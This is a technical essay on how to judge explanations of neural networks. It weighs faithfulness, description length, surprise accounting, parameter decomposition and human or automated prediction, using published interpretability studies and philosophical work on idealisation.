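The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map reached nearly perfect accuracy at every step, including before training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's progress.

A perfect interchange score can therefore reflect the map rather than the network. But the maps have limits in practice. On another task, one algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy even with a complex map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map's limited capacity. The maps for the indirect-object task also scored poorly on names absent from their training data.

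### Restricting the tests

The failure on new names suggests testing an alignment on inputs that differ from those used to find it. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and that map may memorise every case. A map that keeps working on new names, sentence types and tasks is much better evidence that the algorithm is in the network, though not proof.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. This is reasonable if networks store their variables as directions, but the result then depends on that assumption. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks can store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but that nobody had yet found a non-linearly stored causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma, because linear maps may miss real variables while unrestricted maps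 can find anything.

Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing weights, so it cannot affect the output. Suppose its value is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman". Suppose also that the model does use a separate direction, which is negative for singular verbs and positive for plural ones. For "The man next to the counter", the two values might be (−3, −1), and the model continues with "is".

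Suppose we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are the sum and difference of the two values, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. For the matching sentence about a woman, the values are (3, −1), so the sum is 2, compared with −4 for the first sentence. If we copy only the sum into the first sentence and rotate back, its values become (0, 2). The second value is now positive, so the model writes "are". Gender appears to control the verb, although the gender neuron is connected to nothing. In this toy case, a swap between two sentences about women would expose the mistake, because the verb would remain "is". But the paper reports that a standard search, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, found spurious features of this kind in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

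One could also accept that a network may have several good explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If researchers only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be enough. I find this convincing for $u_3$, where "OR" and "AND" are both simplifications of a count. It is less convincing for the two-unit XOR circuits, because someone who knows only one of them will wrongly expect the network to fail when that circuit is damaged.

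### Setting a threshold

Faithfulness is more useful as a condition that a description must meet than as a score to maximise, because a score would always favour the weights. The condition still excludes a circuit that fails where the network does not, a list of formulas presented as an account of mechanism, and a gender variable that the network never uses.

Someone still has to choose how faithful a description must be. Gauderis and colleagues require an explanation to contain enough detail to reconstruct each part it covers to within a tolerance that the user sets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the right precision depends on the purpose, since guarantees about a critical system need more precision than routine monitoring. With zero tolerance, the weights and the layer-by-layer region list pass, while nearly every circuit found in an ordinary language model fails. With a looser tolerance,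 some circuits pass too, and they may contradict one another. Faithfulness is then not enough to decide among the descriptions that pass, and Gauderis and colleagues would take the least complex one.

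## Can description length decide between them?

When several descriptions pass a faithfulness threshold, it seems natural to take the simplest. The minimum description length principle is a way to measure simplicity and weigh it against accuracy. Statisticians use it to choose the model that lets them write down a data set in the fewest bits. Here the data are a network's outputs, and the models are competing descriptions of the network.

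### The two-part code

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a list of inputs, and the sender wants to tell the receiver what the network returns on each. The sender first transmits a description of the network, $M$, and then whatever corrections the receiver needs to recover the true outputs, $D$. The total length is

$$L(D) = L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

A more detailed description is longer but usually needs shorter corrections. An exact description needs no corrections, so they add nothing to its total length. Exact and approximate descriptions can therefore be compared by the total length of the description and its corrections.

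If the output is yes or no, the corrections only have to identify the wrong predictions. When a fraction $p$ of the predictions are wrong and the errors follow no pattern, this takes about

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input. For $p = 0.02$ this is 0.1414 bits, or 1,414 bits for 10,000 inputs. We can check this by counting. There are about $2^{1409}$ ways to choose 200 wrong predictions out of 10,000, so a number of about 1,409 bits is enough to pick out the right choice.

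### An invented example

In a made-up example, a circuit takes 2,000 bits to describe and correctly predicts a network's yes/no output on 98% of inputs. The network's weights take 80,000 bits to describe and predict every output correctly. The sender could instead transmit a table of the outputs, using one bit per output.

| Number of inputs | Circuit and corrections | Weights | Table of outputs |
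|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,141 | 80,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,414 | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 16,144 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 143,441 | 80,000 | 1,000,000 |

The table is shortest up to about 2,300 inputs, the circuit from there to about 551,000, and the weights beyond that. Nothing about the network determines how many inputs to count. As that number grows, any exact description of finite length eventually beats any description with a fixed error rate, however unreadable the exact one is.

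The totals also depend on the errors having no pattern. Suppose all the errors occur on inputs that contain a negation, and another 100 bits can state this exception. The improved circuit then takes 2,100 bits for any number of inputs, so the weights never become the shorter description. A calculated total is only an upper limit, because somebody may later find a pattern in the errors.

The table needs one bit per output only if yes and no are about equally common. If the network outputs yes on 98% of inputs, the description "always yes" needs as many corrections as the circuit but is nearly 2,000 bits shorter.

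### Region lists and real circuits

A written-out list of regions takes far more bits than the network's weights. The network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has $2^{100}$ regions, while its weights take about 2.5 million bits. Neither description needs corrections, so the list is longer no matter how many input examples they have to cover.

The sender could transmit only the regions that the listed inputs fall into. But the formula for a yes/no output on 784 pixels has 785 numbers, which take 25,120 bits at 32 bits each, before counting the region's borders. Sending a region is therefore shorter than listing its outputs at one bit each only if it contains more than 25,120 of the inputs. This could happen in a network like the sparse one that Chu and colleagues trained on images of coats and pullovers, where one region held over 98% of the training images.

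Real circuits can also take many bits to describe. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, with its 26 attention heads and all the feed-forward blocks, contains about 62 million weights, or 2 billion bits, not counting the token vectors. The description "find the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that is left" has 72 characters, or 576 bits at eight bits each. It gives a different name from the one the model scores higher on 0.7% of the task's sentences, so corrections add about 0.06 bits per sentence, or 602 bits for 10,000 sentences.

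The one-sentence rule is by far the shortest of these descriptions, and it mentions no heads. Description length measured on outputs therefore favours a summary of behaviour over both the partition and the circuit. It can favour a circuit only if the receiver must also recover some of the network's internal steps.

### The shortest explanation above a floor

Gauderis and colleagues start from the same two-part code but do not add its two parts. Statisticians need the sum because their data are noisy, and a model that fits every point would also fit the noise. A trained network has no such noise, since we have its complete formula. Gauderis and colleagues therefore limit the error and look for the shortest explanation within that limit.

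This makes the result depend on the error limit instead of on an arbitrary number of inputs. In the invented example, a limit of 2% error selects the circuit and a limit of 1% selects the weights, for any number of inputs.

They then split the length of an explanation in two. Representation complexity is the length needed to write down a diagram of the parts and connections, plus the function each part computes. Interpretation complexity is the length needed to relate those functions to concepts the reader already has. A computer can calculate the first, but the second depends on the reader. The sum of the two is an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation.

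The paper shows how to calculate representation complexity with the example of a linear classifier that maps 64 features to four scores, two for animals and two for colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire in the diagram counts as 16.

| Diagram | Weights | Boxes and wires | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix for everything | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts that share an intermediate step | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
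| The same, without the link from that step to the colour part | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

The last diagram is the shortest of the three, and it also separates animals from colours. But the animal part still multiplies by two matrices in a row, and a single matrix with 64 weights could replace both. The diagram would then shrink to 128 weights and seven boxes and wires, for a total of 1,136 bits, but it would no longer show the intermediate step. A limit on output error alone would allow this change. Gauderis and colleagues' stricter condition, that the reader can reconstruct each part the explanation covers, would rule it out.

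Their parsimony criterion specifies when rewriting a model $M$ as $M'$ makes the explanation more concise:

$$L^{\text{rep}}(M) - L^{\text{rep}}(M') \ \ge\ L^{\text{int}}(M') - L^{\text{int}}(M).$$

The reduction in representation complexity must be at least as large as any increase in interpretation complexity. This follows from adding the two complexities, but nobody can apply it without knowing the interpretation complexities.

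Gauderis and colleagues connect the two costs using a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the weak principle of explanatory optimism. It says, roughly, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to do its task. If so, the regularities that make a network compressible may often be ones that people recognise. A researcher can build this assumption into the code by giving shorter codewords to structures that people tend to find readable, such as sparse ones. If a shorter code always goes with a lower interpretation cost, every compression meets the criterion.

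Gauderis and colleagues correctly point out that none of their formal results assume the conjecture, but the guarantee requires a code that already ranks models by how easy they are to interpret. Building such a code takes the knowledge about readers that the measure was supposed to replace.

### Description length for sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, looked at whether the shortest code is also a readable one. They studied sparse autoencoders, whose features often serve as the parts of circuits. If an autoencoder has $D$ features and uses $L_0$ of them on an input, with $B$ bits of precision each, describing one activation takes at most about

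$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. Using fewer features at a time usually requires a larger dictionary to keep the same accuracy, and a larger dictionary makes each feature more expensive to name. The shortest code therefore lies somewhere between the extremes.

They trained autoencoders of many sizes on MNIST, all with about the same reconstruction error, and measured the description length of each. The autoencoder with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Autoencoders that used more features at a time had features that looked like small fragments of digits, and those that used fewer had features that looked like whole digits from the data set. The strokes seem the most useful of the three, but the evidence is limited to one simple data set and the researchers' own impression of a sample of features. They did not test whether the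 strokes helped readers understand the network better.

The study also shows how description length differs from sparsity. Suppose two properties, A and B, are independent and each holds half the time. An autoencoder can have one feature for each property, or three features for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-feature version is sparser, with 0.75 active features on average instead of 1, but it takes 2.43 bits per input instead of 2. If A and B usually occur together, with "both" at 45% and each alone at 5%, the three-feature version takes only 1.57 bits, while the two-feature version still takes 2. A researcher who only counted active features would choose three features in both cases.

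For GPT-2, Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that an autoencoder with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. They give 13,993 bits for an extreme dictionary with a separate entry for every possible 128-token text, but their formula adds two terms, 7 and 1,999, which makes 2,006. Multiplying them gives the published figure. With either figure, the autoencoder has the shortest code of the three, although it is the only one that loses information.

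A receiver who has GPT-2's weights needs far fewer bits per token. Each token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 takes 15.6 bits, and the receiver can run the model on the text to get every activation exactly. The 124 million weights of GPT-2 small take about 4 billion bits to send, but the savings make up for that within about three million tokens. After that, sending the weights gives the shorter total description, as in the invented example.

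Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this result by comparing only autoencoders and by requiring "independent additivity", which means that a reader must be able to understand each feature separately and add the explanations together. This is a sensible condition for readability, but it does not follow from description length.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition applies the principle to the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) observes that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the full list of weights as a sum of components, each itself a list of weights. It trains the components to add up to the original weights, with each component as simple as possible and as few as possible needed on any one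 input.

Simplicity here means low rank. A rank-one matrix responds to one input direction and produces output along one direction, while higher-rank matrices use more directions. In each training step, the method estimates how much each component contributes to the output, keeps only the top few, and adjusts those to reproduce the network's output without the rest. Braun and colleagues tried it on three toy networks with known mechanisms, including one that represents many features with fewer units. The method recovered the mechanisms with small errors, even when one was spread over several layers.

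*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation the approach required by using only rank-one pieces and testing them with random partial ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a further version to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. It split the model's 24 internal weight matrices into rank-one pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, the model needed 205 of these for each token, or about 2%.

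The whole decomposition saves little. Each piece consists of either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so all the pieces together take between 15 and 38 million, compared with about 28 million for the matrices themselves. But the pieces needed for one token take fewer than 0.8 million.

That part is only approximately sufficient. Keeping just the pieces marked as necessary raised the model's average prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

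Counting active components can also favor a useless description. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a separate component for every input that produces the right output on that input. Each input then needs only one component, but the collection is a lookup table that explains nothing about new inputs. To exclude it, they require that unneeded components can be ablated in any combination without changing the output, and they train against an adversary that searches for harmful combinations. A long enough search still finds them. The divergence between the original and ablated models' output probabilities was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

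They don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, because an adversary can add up many tiny effects that would normally cancel. They aren't sure how much robustness to demand. They also want to shorten the description of the computation, and they call the length of the weights in use "merely a proxy" for this.

The count of 205 leaves out the information needed to identify which pieces are needed. Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to predict this from the model's activations. Based on its published dimensions, the second network's eight main layers alone contain about 400 million weights, six times as many as the model it helps to explain.

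Lee Sharkey worked on both the autoencoder study and the parameter decompositions. In Daniel Filan's interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, he was undecided about whether a natural network has one true decomposition. He suggested that the explanation we prefer may simply be the shortest one. Preferring the shortest would help to choose among the many circuits that pass a faithfulness test, but some ties would remain. In the hand-built XOR network, for example, both working circuits have two units and take nearly the same number of bits to describe.

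### Surprise accounting

Jacob Hilton introduced a related score for explanations in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. The score adds, in bits, the surprise of the explanation (the number of things in it that happened to work out) and the surprise that remains once we accept the explanation.

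Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that returns TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate returns TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so each output is now less surprising. The remaining steps of the explanation use the fact that the circuit's lower half is its upper half with every AND, OR and NOT arranged to give the opposite result.

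| What the explanation includes | Surprise of explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

According to the full explanation, the last gate combines a statement with its own negation, and one of the two is always true. Someone who only wanted to transmit the outputs could just write "always TRUE". Surprise accounting instead measures how well an explanation accounts for why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE, which is closer to what circuit researchers want.

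Judged by description length, a lookup table is a good enough explanation if nothing else has a lower total length. A list of regions would qualify on the same condition, but the weights of a large network are already a much shorter description than the list.

ARC thinks guaranteed bounds are unworkable for large networks in the long run, and prefers explanations that estimate the effect of unexplained parts. For the model that finds the largest number, such an explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the group has since moved to theoretical work on simpler models, including networks with random weights. So surprise accounting has a worked example, but no one can yet compute the score for a language model.

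### The choice of language

All of these measures depend on the description language. Hilton's one bit for the OR gate assumes that each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If the gate could be any of the 16 two-input gates, specifying OR would take four bits.

The classifier example has the same weakness. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits they assign to each part matters less than which diagram comes out shorter, but changing those numbers can reverse the ranking. If each box or wire took 75 bits instead of 16, the single matrix would take 2,273 bits and the separated diagram 2,275. The shortest diagram would then be the single matrix, which mixes animals and colours.

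By a standard theorem, the lengths of a network's shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates between the languages. The translator's length is the same for every network, so it matters little when the descriptions are long enough. But at 10,000 inputs, the invented circuit's description is only 76,586 bits (less than 10 kilobytes) shorter than the weights, and a translator can easily be longer than that.

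Researchers can at least choose one language before they compare descriptions. Otherwise, anyone could define a single symbol to mean "the weights of GPT-2" and claim an exact description that is one symbol long.

### Short descriptions that nobody can read

Compressing a circuit description into a zip file makes it shorter but unreadable. The script, data and random seed that reproduce a network's weights have the same problem. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that a concise description may be hard for a person to interpret. They warn, for instance, that a compression might replace parts that respond to simple directions with parts that combine their inputs in more complicated ways.

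The studies that found readable components all limited the form of the description first. Ayonrinde and colleagues allowed only features that combine by addition, and the parameter decompositions use components of low rank. Sharkey told Filan that he thought rank was a fairly reasonable measure of simplicity, though he and his colleagues were not fully happy with it. Shortness seems to help researchers compare descriptions that already have a readable form, but it does not produce that form by itself.

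The standard measure also ignores how long it takes to use a description. For a network with 100 hidden units, the short program that prints a region list from the weights has to go through $2^{100}$ patterns, which no computer could finish. One classic correction, due to Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, but here that adds only about 100 bits to a program of 2.5 million bits.

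Gauderis and colleagues concede that standard complexity assumes unlimited computing power and so models human readers poorly. They suggest a recent alternative, epiplexity, which aims to measure the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. To use it here, researchers would need to estimate how much computation a person can do while reading a circuit or region list.

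## Can predictive power and human understanding decide between them?

For a human reader, the effort of using a description matters more than its size. Black and colleagues accept a similar test for their own approach, writing that regions are harder to reason about than directions and so "will need to give us greater predictive power to be worth the cost".

A machine can predict every output by running an exact description, but it can also do this by running the network. A fair test therefore has to limit the reader's effort and measure how much a person can predict without repeating the network's arithmetic.

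The network with twenty pairs of units adds up twenty distances. To predict its output on a new input, a reader of the circuit description does twenty subtractions and a sum. A reader of the region list compares the two numbers in each position, finds the right entry among 1,048,576, and applies its formula. This takes little more arithmetic, and the formula also gives the exact effect of a small change to the input, as long as the change does not cross a region border. The two descriptions differ more on other questions. A reader of the circuit can immediately tell that the output is above 100 exactly when the distances add up to more than 100, whereas a reader of the list would have to search a million regions to find those inputs. A list with one formula per region also can't be used to predict the output after someone deletes a unit.

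In most trained networks, even looking up a new input's region is hard. The borders between regions depend on the weights of every layer, so we normally have to run the network to find the right one. The list saves work only if we already know that the input lies in a region we have seen. OpenBox's experiments showed that similar images often share a region, but a reader has to check the region's inequalities to be sure that a new image lies in it.

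### What counts as a prediction

Simulatability is how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that we can see it as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model makes the predictions. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Hase and Bansal distinguished two versions in 2020. In forward simulation, the reader gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader gets an input, its output and an explanation, and predicts the model's output on an altered input.

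Circuit researchers more often predict the effect of intervening on the network's parts. They can do this accurately and still fail to predict how the network will behave on new inputs. Predictions that hold for familiar kinds of input can also fail for unfamiliar ones.

Rival explanations also tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation. In one explanation, the model uses a person's profession as a stand-in for gender, and in another it uses gender directly. Both findings are reproducible, but they imply different behaviour outside the usual data, so testing the model on unusual inputs can decide between them. The paper also calls for interpretations that predict failures existing evaluations miss. Such predictions would make a description useful in a way that the weights alone are not, since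 nobody can run a network on every input in advance.

### Circuits on new versions of a task

A modest test of a circuit is whether it still works when the prompts change but the task stays the same. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran this test on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the grammar, difficulty or subject matter. For instance, the indirect-object task had versions with two or three people and versions with single letters in place of names.

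For each version, they found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They then compared the versions in pairs, and counted a circuit as transferring if it did about as well on the other version as that version's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise.

| Task | Pairs of versions | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
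| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

If we count each direction separately, 172 of the 272 transfers succeeded, or 63%. Some failures were large. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks for the contents of one box. For Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. (A score of 1 matches the model, and 0 is no better than ablating everything.)

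A reader who had learned the rule "find the box and name its object" would still predict the model's correct answers to both kinds of question, but would be wrong to expect the same parts of the model to produce both sets of answers. A circuit's verbal summary can therefore predict outputs over a wider range of inputs than the circuit itself, and the reader may not notice where the description of the parts stops being true.

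A circuit with high faithfulness can still combine separate mechanisms, and describing it as one algorithm would then be wrong. Rai and colleagues looked for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, so the two tasks evidently rely on different parts. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the entity-binding circuit.

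Rai and colleagues address this by grouping the prompts according to which connections matter most for each, then finding a circuit for every group. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the groups largely separated the two versions. But the groups' circuits clearly divided the work along the same lines in only four of those pairs, and for the other 129 pairs the grouping was not consistently more informative than a random split.

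This remedy makes a circuit description more like a partition description, since it divides the inputs and gives a separate account of each group. But to use the description on a new prompt, a reader has to know which group the prompt belongs to, and Rai and colleagues leave open how to decide that. REALM had the same problem with the gate that assigns inputs to regimes.

### Signs that predict without explaining

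Predicting what a model will do on unfamiliar data may not require knowing its mechanism. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Each training string was either properly nested, such as "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as "(()". A model could therefore label every training string correctly by checking the nesting or by counting. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of each parenthesis but were not properly nested, so a model that counts would accept them and one that checks nesting would reject them.

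All the models were at least 99% accurate on the familiar kind of string, yet they split into groups on the test strings. A small group of one-layer models, separate from the counters and the nesters, judged strings by the first symbol alone. They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the unbalanced ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models suppress it on familiar data. If so, a circuit description could match such a model perfectly on familiar strings without showing how the model behaves on others.

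Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the nesting rule in the models' attention, using only familiar strings. In some models, an attention head at the end of the string distinguishes positions by whether closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to that point. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the test strings. But ablation showed that some of these heads work against the rule, even though their presence predicts that the model will follow it. Ablating a head also had only weakly related effects on familiar strings and test strings.

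So the best predictor of a model's behaviour can be a poor account of its mechanism. Li and colleagues accept this, taking the instrumentalist view that a scientific concept succeeds if it yields correct predictions. But their method needs a population of models in which some follow a nesting rule and others a counting rule, and someone studying a single large model seldom has such a population. There is also little reason to expect a head that opposes a rule to predict the effect of editing that head.

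Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that causal knowledge did help with a different question, predicting whether a particular answer is correct. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks and changed the prompts in ways that made the model less accurate, such as adding typos or translating names.

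Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that the model is known to use on ordinary prompts. In the indirect-object task, the algorithm has a variable for the position of the right name. The method copies the activations that hold this variable from the new prompt into several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. If the answers change as the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the variable properly, and its answer to the new prompt is probably right.

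The method was the best of those tested on eight of the ten kinds of changed prompt. When Huang and colleagues changed the language of the names, its AUC was 0.997, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 99.7% of the time. The AUC for the model's own confidence was 0.767. The method's advantage depended on knowing the algorithm. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, the researchers knew little more than how the model handles multiple choice, and on ordinary prompts the method did slightly worse than confidence (0.785 against 0.810).

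The two studies do not contradict each other. Li and colleagues predicted a rule before seeing the model process any unfamiliar string, whereas Huang and colleagues had the activations from the prompt in question. Counterfactual simulation also runs the model many times for each prediction, so a person could not do it from a written description. The circuit description still helps by identifying the activations worth checking.

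A complete region list also gives the network's correct output for unfamiliar inputs, but those inputs are the most likely to fall outside a partial list such as OpenBox's.

### Predicting errors with a condensed circuit

A circuit with hundreds of connections is hard to use for prediction, even if it is faithful. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tries to make circuits smaller by changing the model. The procedure starts with all connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks in place, then repeats four steps.

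1. It ranks the remaining connections by their estimated effect on the task.
2. It cuts the weakest, up to 30% at a time, by giving them their values from a prompt with a different answer.
3. It trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's output probabilities.
4. It keeps the cut if accuracy on the task and performance on other text stay within 5% of their starting values. Otherwise it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

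Training on the original model's probabilities rather than the right answers is meant to stop the circuit from learning a new way to do the task. Senthil Kumar applied the procedure three times to each combination of four tasks and eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one the leading search method found in the original model at similar accuracy. On average, it had about an eighth as many connections.

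The condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. The median KL divergence between their output probabilities was 0.215, where 0 means identical. In nats, the usual unit, this means the circuit typically assigns the original model's choices about 81% of the probability the original assigns them.

Senthil Kumar also tested whether a circuit can predict the original model's mistakes. If it can, its margin in favour of the right answer should be small or negative on prompts the original gets wrong. The table gives the AUC for this prediction in four of the eleven combinations with enough suitable errors. A frozen circuit is one found in the original model, with its weights unchanged.

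| Task and model | Connections in condensed circuit | Condensed | Frozen, same size | Frozen, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 453 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.992 (600 connections) |
| Verb agreement, Qwen3-4B | 190 | 0.894 | 0.645 | 1.000 (43,993) |
| Repeated sequences, Llama-3.2-1B | 104 | 0.898 | 0.690 | 0.907 (600) |
| Repeated sequences, Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.796 | 0.333 | 0.834 (2,000) |
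| Median of all eleven | | 0.894 | 0.645 | 0.981 |

At equal size, the condensed circuit did better in ten of the eleven combinations. Frozen circuits did better still when their size was not limited. In four combinations, though, the full-size frozen circuit was the entire model, so it predicted the model's errors perfectly.

The comparison at equal size favours the condensed circuit because its added weights were trained to imitate the original model. Those weights are also part of the description, but the connection count omits them. The four connections in Gemma-3-4B also join whole heads and blocks, each with its own internal computation. As in Huang and colleagues' experiments, a machine makes the prediction by running the circuit.

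A small circuit may be easier for a person to understand, and the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small offers a partial check of this. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which have a role in Wang and colleagues' account of the task. The frozen circuit needs 61 heads to reach the same accuracy, and 36 of them have no published role.

The condensed model also follows the published algorithm more closely than GPT-2 small does. When Senthil Kumar changed the variable that tells later heads which name to avoid, the condensed model's answer changed as the algorithm predicts in 93% of cases, compared with 64.5% for GPT-2 small. The difference may come partly from GPT-2 small's many remaining connections, which could counteract the change. Even so, a reader who learns the algorithm from the condensed model should expect it to predict the effects of interventions on GPT-2 small less accurately.

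### What people manage to predict

None of these experiments had a person make the predictions. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using explanations simpler than either a region list or a circuit. They showed 200 participants a series of jagged curves and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each. A curve with an added peak belonged to class A, and one with an added valley to class B. Random peaks and valleys of similar size made the added one hard to spot, so a coloured band marked where it was.

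The researchers used no real AI, so they could control exactly how accurate the explanations were. Some participants saw a band that covered the right stretch of the curve. For others, the researchers shifted the band so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that stretch. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback, then made predictions for 20 more without it.

| Share of the band in the right place | Average correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
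|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The difference in participants' accuracy between explanations that were 100% and 85% correct could be due to chance. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% correctness, and lowering correctness further to 55% made no meaningful difference. With fully correct explanations, some participants predicted very well and others stayed near chance. When explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than three quarters of the curves right.

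The first row is evidence against the idea that an exact explanation is enough. The band was in the right place every time and the rule fits in one sentence, but only about a quarter of the participants could say what it was. The band showed them where to look, but they still had to work out what to look for. A region's formula has a similar limit, since it shows how much each input feature counts in that region but not why. The lower rows suggest that approximate descriptions can become useless well before they are mostly wrong. We cannot apply the same thresholds to circuits, because a band that is 85% in the right place has little in common with a circuit that keeps 85% of a logit difference.

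Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern, so a good prediction score does not prove understanding. Participants' ratings of the explanations were not a reliable measure either, because they tracked performance only when the explanations were fully correct.

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models in place of human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a language model may predict another model's answer without using the explanation, because it would have given the same answer itself. Comparing predictions made with and without the explanation helps to detect this.

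To compare regions and circuits fairly, researchers would have to give one group of people the region description of a network and a matched group the circuit description of the same network, then ask both groups the same questions and allow them the same time. Chu, Woods, Shafran and their colleagues did not make this comparison in their work on region-based methods.

### Real patterns and useful falsehoods

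Even a well-run experiment would not settle how much error a reader should accept for a shorter description. Daniel Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) implies that this question need not have a single answer. On Dennett's account, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, which records every bit separately. That description may treat part of the data as noise, and two observers may reasonably differ on which part is noise.

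Suppose the data are a network's yes/no answers to 1,000 questions, so the bit map takes 1,000 bits. One observer has a 20-bit rule that is wrong 10% of the time. Another has a 300-bit rule that is wrong 2% of the time. The totals are about 489 and 441 bits when corrections are included, as in a two-part code. Both observers have found a real pattern. The second has the shorter total, but the first can apply the 20-bit rule much faster and may prefer it if mistakes do little harm.

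On this view, a circuit can describe something real in a network without being exact. But the standard is lenient enough that the rule "always yes" also qualifies for a network that nearly always answers yes, as do rival circuits that give incompatible accounts of the same behaviour. The view therefore justifies approximate descriptions in general, but doesn't provide a way to choose between them.

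Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), and Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), go further and argue that a falsehood, such as an idealisation, can improve scientific understanding. The ideal gas law is a standard example. It treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, which is false of every gas, but it makes clear how pressure depends on temperature and volume. A model that included every molecular force would be more accurate but would make this dependence harder to see. Will Fleisher applies the same reasoning to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), arguing that a simplified model of an AI system can help people understand the system even though the model is not fully faithful to it.

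The two-unit network with slightly wrong weights fits this argument. The statement that it computes the distance between two numbers is slightly false, but someone who knows only this statement understands the network better than someone who has memorised the four exact formulas without noticing what they have in common.

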